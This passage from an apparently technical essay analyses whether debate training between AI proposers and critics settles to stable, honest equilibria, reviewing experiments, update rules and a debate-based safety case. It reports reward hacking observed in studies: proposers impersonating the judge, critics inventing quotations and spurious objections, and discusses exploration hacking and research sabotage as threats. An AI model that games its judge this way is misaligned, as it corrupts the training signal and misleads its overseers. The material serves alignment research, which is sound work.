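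Most importantly, the test checks for an equilibrium rather than stability. A fresh critic gains nothing at the exact mixed equilibrium of the honest-or-lie game, yet simultaneous steps move the players away from it. Conversely, the origin of V = x²/2 + 2xy + 3y²/2 is stable, but a fresh x-player gains easily while y is frozen.

### Disturbing a checkpoint and watching whether it returns

The most direct test of local stability is to disturb the debaters and continue training. The engineer makes two copies of a checkpoint and changes one slightly, for example by fine-tuning the proposer on a few false answers or the critic on a few needless concessions. Both copies train under the same settings and on the same questions. The unchanged copy is needed for comparison because its behavior will change during training too. At intervals, the engineer compares how often the debaters in each copy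 lie and attack, and how much the two copies' answers to the same questions differ.

The disturbance has to be large enough to see and small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Trying two sizes tests the approximation, because in the linear range doubling the disturbance should double the resulting difference at every later time. The disturbance also has to affect a behaviour that matters, and random noise added to a billion weights will mostly change things unrelated to honesty.

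How long the test must run depends on how quickly a disturbance grows or shrinks. In the honest-or-lie game with a KL penalty of weight 0.05, a disturbance shrinks to about 23% of its original size after 200 units of learning time. Without the penalty, and with steps of size 1, it grows by 2.7% in 200 steps. A test of this length would easily detect the damping in the first case, but it could not distinguish the growth in the second from no change. Stopping early can also make a stable point look unstable, because some disturbances grow before they die away.

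It does not always matter if a debater fails to return to its earlier behaviour after a disturbance. In the unpenalised game, the critic's readiness to attack lies can shift without harm as long as it stays above the threshold of 1/6. An engineer who finds a direction in which a debater does not return should therefore also measure how far the debater can move that way before honesty stops being the best strategy.

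Kenton and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a much larger disturbance. They prompted the proposer to give wrong answers, and training still raised it to about the same peak accuracy as before. But the misleading prompt stayed in place throughout, and training began from the original model, so the experiment did not test whether a trained model returns to its rest point. The proposer also recovered when it trained without a critic, so the recovery did not depend on debate. When they prompted the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the critic did not recover and kept inventing errors, which the judge kept believing.

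### Repeating the run with other seeds

If whole runs with different random seeds produce debaters that behave alike, the settings probably lead to one outcome, or at least one kind of outcome. If the debaters differ, the game may have several equilibria or a flat set of them, or the runs may not have settled. Playing the proposer from one run against the critic from another helps show how substantial the differences are. A critic that does well only against the proposer it trained with has learned that proposer's habits.

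A few runs with different seeds are weak evidence that training always ends the same way. If four runs end alike, the probability of a different ending could still be up to 53% (at 95% confidence). Ten matching runs lower that limit to 26%. The runs also usually share a starting model, a judge and a set of questions, so the debaters in all of them may learn to exploit the same flaw in the judge.

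### A run in which the proposer barely moved

All these tests assume that the debaters learned something. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on prover-estimator debate, in which the critic estimates the probabilities of the proposer's subclaims. The questions were about passages of several thousand words. When a debate reached a simple enough subclaim, a stronger language model checked it several times, and the majority verdict was used.

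The two debaters had separate weights. The critic learned from the checked subclaims by supervised learning in every iteration, while the proposer had one reinforcement learning update, with a KL penalty, every five iterations. This schedule follows the idea that the proposer leads and the critic, as the follower, keeps up with it.

The critic's accuracy stayed around 0.6 without a clear trend, and its errors fluctuated almost as much as when none of the models were trained. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter models, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the critic's estimates were all near 0.5.

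Guan and Hou attribute this to an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that the equilibrium of a debate may be honest but not learnable by gradient methods. They consider the failure structural, not just a matter of scale. The theory of smooth games allows such failures, since a Stackelberg equilibrium can be unstable at a given ratio of learning rates. But a run that failed this way would move away from the equilibrium or around it, whereas this proposer hardly left its starting point.

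The simpler explanation is that little learning of any kind took place. In 100 iterations the smallest proposer received at most 20 updates, and its reward came from noisy verdicts on incoherent subclaims. Guan and Hou note that a frozen proposer would probably have produced similar results. They list small models, shallow debates and weak supervision of the subclaims as limitations. In their summary they also describe agents converging to degenerate strategies, which is hard to reconcile with a proposer whose policy barely changed.

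Model size alone can't explain the result, because Arnesen and colleagues used questions from the same reading-comprehension dataset to train an 8-billion-weight debater, and it clearly improved. But their method made learning easier. They assigned the debaters fixed answers, began with supervised training on existing debates, and used thousands of preference pairs.

A few more runs could separate the two explanations. The first would reward the proposer for something easy, such as shorter subclaims, with the same optimiser and number of updates, to test whether the training setup can change its behaviour at all. The next would train the proposer against a frozen critic. If the proposer learned to exploit the frozen critic but failed to settle when both trained together, the mismatch would be a good explanation. If it still learned nothing, the interaction between the players could not be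 the cause. Guan and Hou also propose trying a frozen critic, after making the checks more reliable and training the critic to give calibrated estimates.

### A run that levelled off

Kenton and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of settling. Their frozen judge was slightly better at the mathematics problems than the debaters at the start, but the debaters soon overtook it. The problems had known answers, which were not used in the debaters' rewards, so the researchers could check the judge's verdicts against them throughout.

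| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Proposer and judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Rewards from the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and true ones. Perhaps more importantly, accuracy in debate stayed near its peak, and the correlation between verdicts and truth stayed near its peak for much longer than without a critic. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising. The proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 to 500 words.

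Given the two-point difference in peak accuracy, Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate was better at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. They compared three runs without a critic to four debate runs and a single run with true rewards. The debate runs differed in word limit or prompt, so none repeated another with only a new seed. All four still behaved similarly, which suggests that small changes to the game do not change the outcome.

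To see when learning stopped, Kenton and colleagues played debaters from each point in one training run against opponents saved 5% of training earlier and later. The critic visibly improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for about the first 40%, which is also when accuracy levelled off. After that, win rates were fairly stable, and they saw no clear cycles.

This rules out large cycles of moderate length, but not slow ones, because the table has no match between a late critic and a proposer from the beginning of the run. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter also makes any cycle near a rest point take about four times as many steps, so the run covers less of it.

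The critic's behaviour may also explain why there was no cycle. Early in training, the critic often conceded that an answer was right, but later it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The cycle in the honest-or-lie game depends on attacks raising an honest proposer's win rate, from 70% to 90%. If attacks instead lowered it slightly, from 70% to 65%, the critic would do best to attack every answer, and the proposer would do best to be honest. These choices would form a strict Nash equilibrium, and Boone and Mertikopoulos showed that such equilibria attract the learners they studied. Policy-gradient learners approach a strict equilibrium ever more slowly, so in this case the theory predicts the plateau without cycles that Kenton and colleagues saw.

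Other explanations also fit. The proposer may have reached the limit of its ability, since even rewards based on the true answers raised accuracy by only a few more points. The critic may have stopped improving because the judge was hard to persuade. To test this, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on a frozen proposer's solutions, using the true answers to compute its rewards. The critic soon learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. They suggest that the judge may be too noisy or its verdicts too hard to change. A critic that stops improving for this reason might start improving again with a different judge.

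### Best-of-N sampling as a substitute for training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to find out where debate training would lead without running it. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions from a language model, 50 critiques of each solution and, in a longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored every debate. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question.

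Best-of-n selection then stands in for learning. It draws n options at random from the pool and keeps the one with the best score for the player concerned. If there are N options without ties, the option with rank r (where N is the best) has the probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

Raising n puts more weight on the best options, and the experimenters can raise it separately for each player. They start with the critic, selecting the most damaging critiques of each solution, and then select the solutions that do best against those critiques.

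Across 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics, adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone reduced accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Optimising the critic's responses made no detectable difference, though Arcadia Alignment stresses that its method would miss a small benefit.

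In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, so they consider it essential to train the critic too. This apparent conflict may arise because best-of-n can make an option at most n times as likely. With n = 10, a trick that the model uses once in a thousand answers has a probability of at most 1%. Reinforcement learning can train the model to use the same trick routinely on all questions, as the impersonation of the judge shows. A frozen critic may therefore be good enough against a proposer that only picks the best of its n answers, yet fail against one that has had hundreds of updates to find the critic's weaknesses.

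The method cannot detect instability, because it works backwards through a fixed tree. The critic always replies to the solution it is given, so nothing can cycle. At best, the method indicates the equilibrium that training would reach if it settled. The game also differs from the runs of Kenton and colleagues, because the judge gives its score in a single token and the debaters have no private reasoning.

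### Drift towards the judge's weak points

Debaters can also settle into bad strategies. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits, the critic dominated by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. They believe debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. They found that word limits were enough with the standard judge, but when they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic started bluffing by inventing quotations from the proposer's solution. Letting the proposer reply restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the standard judge.

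They compare their results with a similar experiment by another group, which used easier mathematics problems and a debater with 30 billion weights. The proposer became more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to make harsh and spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. The published curves come from a single seed, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

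It may seem odd that the proposer improved while the judge got worse. The policy gradient explains it. If the proposer is right with probability p, and wins with probability w₁ when it is right and w₀ when it is wrong, then the gradient in the log-odds of being right is

$$p(1-p)\,(w_1-w_0).$$

The proposer's incentive to be right depends only on the difference between its win rate when it is correct, w₁, and its win rate when it is wrong, w₀. A critic that lowers these rates from 90% and 40% to 60% and 10% makes the judge reject many more correct answers but leaves the incentive unchanged. Lowering them to 10% and 0% would cut the incentive to a fifth of its original size. An engineer should therefore track w₁ − w₀ on questions with known answers, as well as the judge's overall accuracy.

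If spurious objections always win more often than honest ones, a critic that makes them can be part of a strict equilibrium, and none of the tests of settling would detect the problem. The critic would return to that equilibrium after a disturbance, reach it from most seeds and look steady in cross-play, and a newly trained critic could not do better.

To detect this kind of drift, the engineer needs a check from outside the game, such as having another judge score saved debates. Arnesen and colleagues did this with an untrained GPT-4o. Across their checkpoints, the win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. The debaters had evidently learned something that did not depend on one judge's quirks. But two language models may share a weakness, such as a preference for long answers, and comparing their verdicts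 would not reveal it.

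## Choosing training settings on the theory's advice

An engineer can guard against cycling without first proving that a run cycles. The theory of smooth games supports using optimistic or extragradient updates, a KL penalty, unequal learning rates and, less strongly, matches against past opponents. Researchers have tried most of these on language models, though rarely in debates and rarely one at a time.

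### Optimistic and extragradient updates

Two players circle an equilibrium because each follows a gradient that goes out of date as the other moves. The optimistic update assumes that the gradient will change over the next step as it did over the last one. With z for both players' weights,

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+h\big(2F(z_t)-F(z_{t-1})\big).$$

In the game V = xy, with F = (y, −x) and step size h = 0.1, a step from (1, 0) takes the players to (1, −0.1), and F changes from (0, −1) to (−0.1, −1). Another ordinary step would take them to (0.99, −0.2), increasing their distance from the origin from 1.005 to 1.010. The optimistic step instead follows 2(−0.1, −1) − (0, −1) = (−0.2, −1) and takes them to (0.98, −0.2), at a distance of 1.0002. The correction it adds to the ordinary direction, (−0.1, 0), points almost straight at the origin.

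Near a rest point, the gradient changes over one step by about hJ²z. The optimistic step therefore acts roughly like an ordinary step in a game with eigenvalues λ + hλ². For λ = bi the extra term is −hb², which is damping. The extragradient update gets a similar correction by taking a trial step and using the gradient found there:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+hF\big(z_t+hF(z_t)\big).$$

The table compares the updates on V = xy and on the damped game with eigenvalues −0.1 ± i.

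| Update | Change in distance per step, V = xy, h = 0.1 | Largest stable step, damped game | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.50% | 0.198 | 1 |
| Optimistic | −0.51% | 0.60 | 1 |
| Extragradient | −0.50% | 1.16 | 2 |

Neither update helps against a real positive eigenvalue, because its square is positive too. The damping also depends on the step size. At the mixed equilibrium of the honest-or-lie game, where λ is about ±0.0164i, ordinary steps of size 1 double the distance from equilibrium about every 5,150 steps, and optimistic steps halve it in about the same number. A run of a few hundred steps would look the same with either. A KL penalty of weight 0.05, by comparison, halves the distance every 93 steps. Optimistic steps help most when rotation is fast enough to limit the step size.

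Sampling noise is also much larger than the correction. If the proposer in that game is 0.5 away from equilibrium in log-odds, one step by the critic changes the proposer's gradient by about 0.00013. With 512 debates per batch, the noise in the difference between two gradients is about 0.012, or ninety times as large. This extra noise makes individual updates much noisier, though most of it cancels over time because each gradient enters the next update with the opposite sign.

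### The APRM ablation

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* tests optimistic updates on language models, in a method called APRM. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the generator, rewrites correct steps of mathematical solutions to make them wrong. Another copy, the reward model, judges whether each step is right. The generator earns 1 if the reward model accepts a wrong step, 0 if it rejects one, and −1 if the step is still right. The reward model earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A separate program determines which steps are wrong by comparing each one with the reference solution. Both models train with PPO, optimistic updates, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many outputs.

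The trained reward model then helps other models solve problems, with at most five samples per step. The reported gain over the strongest trained baseline is 3.4 points, averaged over four solvers and five benchmarks. Averaging the published scores gives a gain of only about 2.3 points. For one solver, the published averages differ by 12.6 points even though no single benchmark differs by more than 6.4, so at least one of those averages must be wrong.

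An ablation removes one component at a time and measures the loss. This one used a single solver, GPT-OSS-20B, on three benchmarks.

| Variant | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full APRM | 85.2% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 80.9% |
| Without optimistic updates | 79.2% |
| Without either | 78.4% |

Without the optimistic updates, APRM scored six points lower and fell below the strongest baseline on all three benchmarks. This is the best evidence for optimism here, but it has no error bars, and the paper does not name the optimiser used instead. If that was Adam, the comparison also changed the scaling of each weight's step and added memory of past gradients, which by itself makes rotation harder to control. A clean ablation would keep the optimiser and change only the coefficients, from 2 and −1 to 1 and 0.

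Optimism and the entropy bonus also do not look like substitutes for the same damping. If both worked by damping rotation, either one might be enough, and most of the loss should come from removing the second. Instead, removing optimism lowered performance by 6.0 points with the entropy bonus in place and by 2.5 points without it. With one run per variant, this could be noise.

APRM also trains one player for five steps while the other stays frozen, then switches. In V = xy, x's gradient is constant while y is frozen, so the optimistic correction is zero for the last four of the five steps. It can be nonzero in the first step only if the program kept the gradient from before the switch. The paper's convergence theorem assumes that both players update together.

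### Why concavity does not guarantee convergence

The theorem has a more serious problem. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus make each player's payoff strongly concave in its own policy. The paper infers that the game is strongly monotone, and hence that optimistic updates converge to its unique equilibrium at a geometric rate. But strong monotonicity also restricts how the players interact. The earlier game with shared interests, in which both players maximise −x²/2 − y²/2 + kxy with k = 2, is a counterexample. The payoff is strongly concave in each player's own variable, yet

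$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-1&k\\k&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\lambda=-1\pm k.$$

If k is above 1, one eigenvalue is real and positive, and the players move away from the fixed point together under both ordinary and optimistic steps. The inference would be valid in a zero-sum game, because the mixed terms cancel.

APRM is close to zero-sum. When the generator's step is wrong, the reward model's reward is 1 − 2r, where r is the generator's reward, so the two rewards are exactly opposed apart from a factor of two. The opposition breaks only on steps that the generator fails to corrupt. The conclusion may therefore hold for APRM even though the argument for it fails.

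The conclusion would still be about policies, because a payoff that is concave in the probabilities need not be concave in a network's weights. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* acknowledges in a footnote that an equilibrium in policies may not correspond to any setting of the weights, and that gradient training may not find it, and the paper does not claim to have found the equilibrium.

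### Guarantees for tables and results for networks

Preference games provide better theorems. Two policies answer the same prompt, and a preference model picks the better response. Preferences can run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so rotation is a natural risk. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, combine extragradient steps with a KL penalty of weight β. Because the two players are symmetric, one policy is enough. Writing θ for its logits and P π for each response's win rate against π,

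$$\theta^{t+1/2}=(1-h\beta)\,\theta^{t}+h\beta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+h\,P\pi^{t},$$

$$\theta^{t+1}=(1-h\beta)\,\theta^{t}+h\beta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+h\,P\pi^{t+1/2}.$$

The distance to the penalised equilibrium, measured by KL divergence, provably shrinks at least as fast as (1 − hβ)ᵗ, down to a floor proportional to the variance of the noise. This guarantee covers the final policy, not just an average of earlier ones.

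But the theorem applies to a table with a separate logit for every response, and it requires the step size h to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. With 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible critiques of up to 1,000 tokens, the permitted step is so small that training would make practically no progress. Larger steps may work, but the theorem would not explain why. The exact update also needs responses drawn uniformly from all possible texts, nearly all of which are gibberish. Zhou and colleagues approximated this by sampling at temperature 2 from the ten most probable tokens.

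In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with Gemma models of 2 billion weights, the best EGPO checkpoints beat the reference model about 77% of the time. Online mirror descent, the most similar method without the extra half-step, beat it about 72% of the time, and EGPO won 56–58% of the matches between the two. These results support the extra half-step, but the preference model that supplied the training signal also judged the matches, so EGPO may have won partly by exploiting that model better. Each EGPO update also takes two iterations, which the researchers list as a limitation.

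Their simulations on small tables fit the eigenvalue account more closely. EGPO's advantage was greatest at β = 0.01, the weakest penalty shown. With stronger penalties, mirror descent did about as well, as one would expect if those penalties had already damped the rotation.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use optimistic updates in a method called ONPO, described in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. Written in logits, their two-step rule reduces to the optimistic update above, with win rates in place of F. They prove that exploitability falls as 1/T, where T is the number of iterations, compared with 1/√T for ordinary mirror descent.

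This guarantee covers the average iterate, a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random for each response. The average can converge while the players keep circling. In the honest-or-lie game with exponential weights, honesty averages exactly 75% over a full cycle, however widely it swings. To use the average, an engineer would have to store every checkpoint, because averaging the networks' weights gives a different policy from picking one network at random. ONPO outputs its last policy instead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the last policy may not converge without a KL term in the game.

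The bound is also loose when the number of possible responses is as large as it is in language. Starting from a uniform policy over 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses, the bound is about 429/T after T iterations. Exploitability in this game can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for the first 429 iterations. The theorem sets the learning rate to at most 1/2, whereas the sensitivity experiments varied it between 67 and 200.

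ONPO still does well in experiments. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, a Mistral model trained with ONPO had a win rate of 42.8%, compared with 35.3% for INPO, the mirror-descent baseline. With a Llama model, the win rates were 48.6% for ONPO and 44.2% for INPO, although INPO was slightly ahead on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. But INPO also includes a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, which ONPO drops, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule.

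### When a debate has no rotation to damp

Results from preference games may not carry over to debate, because the critic reads the answer before it responds. Suppose that the critic, like the policies in these theorems, is a table with separate entries for every answer, and that it is trained with a KL penalty. Its best response to a given answer then does not depend on how often the proposer gives that answer. At the rest point, the critic's gradient for each answer is zero and stays zero when the proposer changes the mix of answers, so the mixed block V_xy is zero. J is therefore symmetric and all its eigenvalues are real, so an optimistic update would have no rotation to correct near the rest point.

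*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separation to show that its game has a unique equilibrium when policies are tables. In its method, AdvGame, an attacker rewrites harmful or harmless requests, and a defender answers them.

A network shares its weights across answers, so rotation can return, as it does in the honest-or-lie game, where the critic cannot tell the answers apart. How much a real debate rotates therefore depends on how well the critic tells answers apart, which the theorems about tables do not cover. If the critic tells them apart well, optimistic updates should matter less in debate than in preference games, but they have not been tested in debate.

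### KL penalties and entropy bonuses

In EGPO's logit updates, a KL penalty of weight β lowers the real part of every eigenvalue by β. Unlike the damping from optimism, this shift does not shrink as the step size does. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.

The APRM ablation supports the entropy bonus, since removing it lowered performance by 4.3 points, but the ablation includes no variant without the KL penalty. Paulus and colleagues put KL penalties of weight 0.1 on both players, which is consistent with the theory but does not isolate the penalties' effect.

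Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed reference is unnecessary because each ONPO update already includes a KL term towards the previous policy. That term does something different. Without optimism, it gives

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^{t}+h\,P\pi^{t},$$

which has no pull towards any fixed point. The term limits the size of each step but leaves the eigenvalues of the continuous system on the imaginary axis. An engineer who wants damping at a mixed equilibrium needs a reference that stays fixed or at least moves more slowly than the policy. For debate, a KL penalty has the strongest theoretical support of these settings, at the price of a biased rest point, but its effect on a debate run still needs an ablation.

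### Unequal learning rates

Letting the critic learn τ times as fast as the proposer, through a higher learning rate or more updates, can stabilise a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the proposer leads, but it does not damp the rotation in V = xy. It also cannot stabilise the game with shared interests above when k exceeds 1, because the determinant of J becomes τ(1 − k²), which is then negative for every τ.

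There is little evidence from language models. Paulus and colleagues report a single learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and APRM gives both players the same number of steps. Guan and Hou updated their critic five times for each update of the proposer, but they tried no other ratio. A drawback of this schedule is that the proposer, which is the model the engineer wants to deploy, gets only a sixth of the updates.

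Unequal rates are therefore worth trying in debate, but not as the default. An engineer could start with equal rates and raise the critic's only if the proposer keeps making gains that the critic later reverses.

### Past opponents and averaged weights

The eigenvalues give no general support for an opponent pool, since a learner that trains against old opponents reacts to where its opponent used to be. If the opponents' ages follow an exponential distribution with a small mean T, the eigenvalues of V = xy change from λ to about λ − Tλ². For λ = ±i, this adds T to the real part, which makes training less stable, whereas an optimistic update makes it more stable. In the damped game with eigenvalues −0.1 ± i, players who met only past opponents would be stable if the mean age were below about 0.1 units of learning time or above about 980. Stability returns at high mean ages because the average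 opponent changes so slowly that each player has time to adapt to it fully.

The reason to use a pool in debate is that it keeps lies in the critic's training data. Suppose the critic from earlier that can recognise lies faces a proposer that lies once in 22,000 answers, and the critic's readiness to attack lies has drifted down to 20%. The reward alone would take about 240,000 units of learning time to bring it back to 50%. If 5% of the critic's debates contained lies from old proposers, it would take about 220 units. A fixed pool adds a term that depends only on the critic's weights, so it leaves intact the cancellation that the stability of strict Nash equilibria depends on.

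APRM draws half of the reward model's training examples from current and past generators, to prevent forgetting, but the paper does not test the past ones separately. The clearest ablation of a related idea comes from AdvGame. Paulus and colleagues sample both players' texts from a moving average of their weights. When they sampled from the current weights instead, the share of successful attacks on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights rose sharply:

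| Variant | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker not trained to break the defender | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores responses separately | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% |

Paulus and colleagues found that averaging the weights mattered more than training the attacker. Damped rotation probably doesn't explain this, because a short average makes rotation worse. They also used the averaged weights as the final model, so averaging may have affected which model they evaluated as well as how it trained. They suggest that without averaging the models overfit to recent changes. They found a slight benefit from an "optimistic" attacker, which trains against the better of two defender responses, but this is not an optimistic gradient step.

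Neither setting has an ablation in debate, though cross-play between late critics and early, lying proposers would show whether a pool does its job.

### Lower variance as a rival explanation

Some changes make training much steadier without moving any eigenvalue. The role-specific baselines of Liu and colleagues are an example. For each game and role, the program keeps a running average b of the rewards R and trains on the difference:

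$$b\leftarrow\alpha b+(1-\alpha)R,\qquad A=R-b.$$

Giving each role its own baseline lowers the noise in the gradient. Suppose the proposer wins 90% of debates, with rewards of 0 and 1. A shared baseline of 0.5 leaves an average squared advantage of 0.25, whereas a proposer baseline of 0.9 leaves 0.09. Without these separate baselines, the models' reasoning collapsed after about 200 steps. An engineer who saw only that collapse might have blamed the game's dynamics and changed the update rule.

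Lower noise could also explain part of the benefit of averaging in AdvGame, and perhaps of the entropy bonus in APRM. It is less likely to explain the gain from optimism, which makes each step noisier. That gain could instead come from a different effective step size or the absence of Adam's memory. The switch to separate scores in AdvGame is further evidence that the quality of the reward can matter as much as the update rule.

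A small experiment would help separate these explanations. The engineer trains debaters with and without the optimistic correction, using the same optimiser and several seeds, and tunes the learning rate for each version. Then the engineer repeats the comparison with the critic frozen. Freezing the critic removes the rotation, so the correction should make little difference. If it still helps as much as before, the gain has some other cause.

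## What a finding of stability would add to a safety argument

Safety arguments for debate assume that training has settled, so a finding of local stability would support a step that currently has little evidence behind it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out one such argument step by step. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection, and they want to show that it won't sabotage the research. They make four claims:

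1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much from any change of policy, however large.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm, because serious sabotage would take many bad actions.

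Local stability bears mainly on the claim about reaching equilibrium, which Buhl and colleagues break into three parts.

| What has to be true | Evidence they propose | Gaps they admit |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of realistic size can be in approximate global equilibrium | A mathematical proof | Nobody knows whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the debaters |
| Training has converged to a local equilibrium | Further training brings diminishing returns, and the outputs look roughly reasonable | None listed |
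| The local equilibrium is approximately the global one | Algorithms can solve Stackelberg games written as tables in linear time | Debate is not a table, training may get stuck, and debaters may avoid strategies that training would reinforce |

A steady win rate and normal-looking answers are weak evidence of convergence, because debaters circling the mixed equilibrium of the honest-or-lie game would show both. A much better test would be to perturb a checkpoint and see whether further training brings it back. But a stable point need not be a local equilibrium, so the engineer would also have to train a fresh opponent or measure the curvature of each player's objective in that player's own parameters.

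A local test can't show that the equilibrium is the global one, and Buhl and colleagues offer little other evidence that it is. They guess that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the box for evidence blank. They also have no good evidence that training won't get stuck at a local optimum. Overall, they say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

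Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch while working on the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has made this gap part of its research agenda. The team wants proofs that training with enough data, time and model capacity produces honest systems, and wants to "develop ways of showing convergence". AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of open questions, also asks how varied and stable the equilibria are when AI systems choose what information to reveal.

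### What the prover-estimator theorems require

The claim that equilibrium play is mostly correct has stronger theoretical support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove it for prover-estimator debate. Let d be the number of levels of subclaims in the proposer's argument. The theorem has three conditions:

- With probability at least 1 − ε/ρ^{d+1} over the questions, a proposer in the permitted class can answer the question and every subclaim correctly.
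- With at least the same probability, the decomposition is ρ-stable, so small errors about the subclaims rarely overturn the conclusion.
- The debaters are within α of a Stackelberg equilibrium with the proposer as leader, where α is below ε/ρ^{d+1}.

The proposer then answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε.

The last condition is very strict. With ρ = 4, as in the drug-study example, three levels and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if α is below 0.01/4⁴, or about 0.00004, even though the payoff from the final round alone can range from −1 to 1. Each additional level divides this limit on α by four.

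Local stability could provide part of what this condition needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several critic updates for each proposer update, to keep the critic close to its best reply. Fiez and Ratliff showed that if a nonsingular rest point stays stable however fast the critic learns, it is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium with the proposer as leader. But the theorem needs a global equilibrium, because its proof compares the current proposer with a fully honest one, whose weights might be very different. A local test can't show how well that honest proposer would do.

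Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest reading success off the proposer's payoff. On nearly every question, a capable, honest proposer earns at least 1/ρ^{d+1} on average against any critic, whereas one that is often wrong earns less against a good critic. But the critic in the run may not be good. If it falls short of its best reply by δ, their soundness theorem implies only that

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] \ge \rho^{d+1}(v-\eta-\delta),$$

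where v is the proposer's expected payoff and η is a small error allowed by the theorem. In the example, ρ^{d+1} is 256. A shortfall of 0.001 therefore takes about 26 percentage points off the guarantee, and at 0.004 a payoff of 1/256 guarantees nothing. A weak critic makes the proposer look more successful than it is, so the payoff can't replace evidence that the critic has converged.

The theorem also does not show that training would find a good critic. The proof constructs one by gradient descent, but each step uses the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure. The bound on the critic's size also grows quickly with the number of subclaims at each level. Raising that number from three to five, with everything else fixed, multiplies the bound by about 107.

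### Stable equilibria can be dishonest

These theorems also assume that the judge answers the simplest subclaims correctly. In the honest-or-lie game, changing only how often an honest proposer wins when the critic attacks shows what can happen when the judge is easier to mislead.

| Honest proposer's win rate under attack | Proposer at equilibrium | Critic at equilibrium | Proposer's overall win rate |
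|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (original game) | Honest 75% of the time | Attacks 12.5% of the time | 72.5% |
| 60% | Always honest | Always attacks | 60% |
| 15% | Always lies | Always attacks | 20% |

Suppose an honest proposer wins 60% of the time when attacked and a lying one wins 20%. Attacking is then the better move whether or not the proposer lies, and the proposer does better by being honest. If the honest proposer wins only 15% of the time when attacked, attacking is still the better move, but the proposer does better by lying. The honest equilibrium exists as long as the honest proposer's win rate under attack is between 20% and 70%.

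Both of these pure equilibria are strict, so they attract the learners that Boone and Mertikopoulos studied. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 and reference policies that choose each option half the time, each game also has a stable rest point at finite weights. The proposer is honest 99.9% of the time at one of these rest points and lies 73% of the time at the other.

A small disturbance to the proposer's log-odds of honesty halves in about 12,600 units of learning time at the honest point and in about 70 at the dishonest one. The honest proposer recovers slowly because its policy is nearly certain. Speed of recovery is therefore a poor measure of safety, since the proposer that usually lies would score better on it.

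Stability also makes a dishonest equilibrium harder to correct. If the engineer fine-tunes the proposer to lie less often and then resumes debate training, the fine-tuning acts as a disturbance, which the training undoes.

No stability test can distinguish these two cases, because V and its derivatives contain no information about which answers are true. The cases differ in honesty's advantage, which is the proposer's win rate when it is right minus its win rate when it is wrong. Against a critic that always attacks, this advantage is 40 points in the first game and −5 in the second.

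The advantage can also change during a run even if the judge is frozen, because the critic may find new ways to attack. Kenton and colleagues saw verdicts become less correlated with the truth during training. When they weakened the judge but let the proposer reply, the correlation started lower than with the standard judge and no reply, and fell at about the same rate.

### How much judges reward honesty

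Recent experiments give a rough idea of honesty's advantage with real judges. Suppose that in each debate one debater defends the true answer and the other a false one. If the judge is right with probability q, the true side wins with probability q and the false side with probability 1 − q, so the advantage is 2q − 1.

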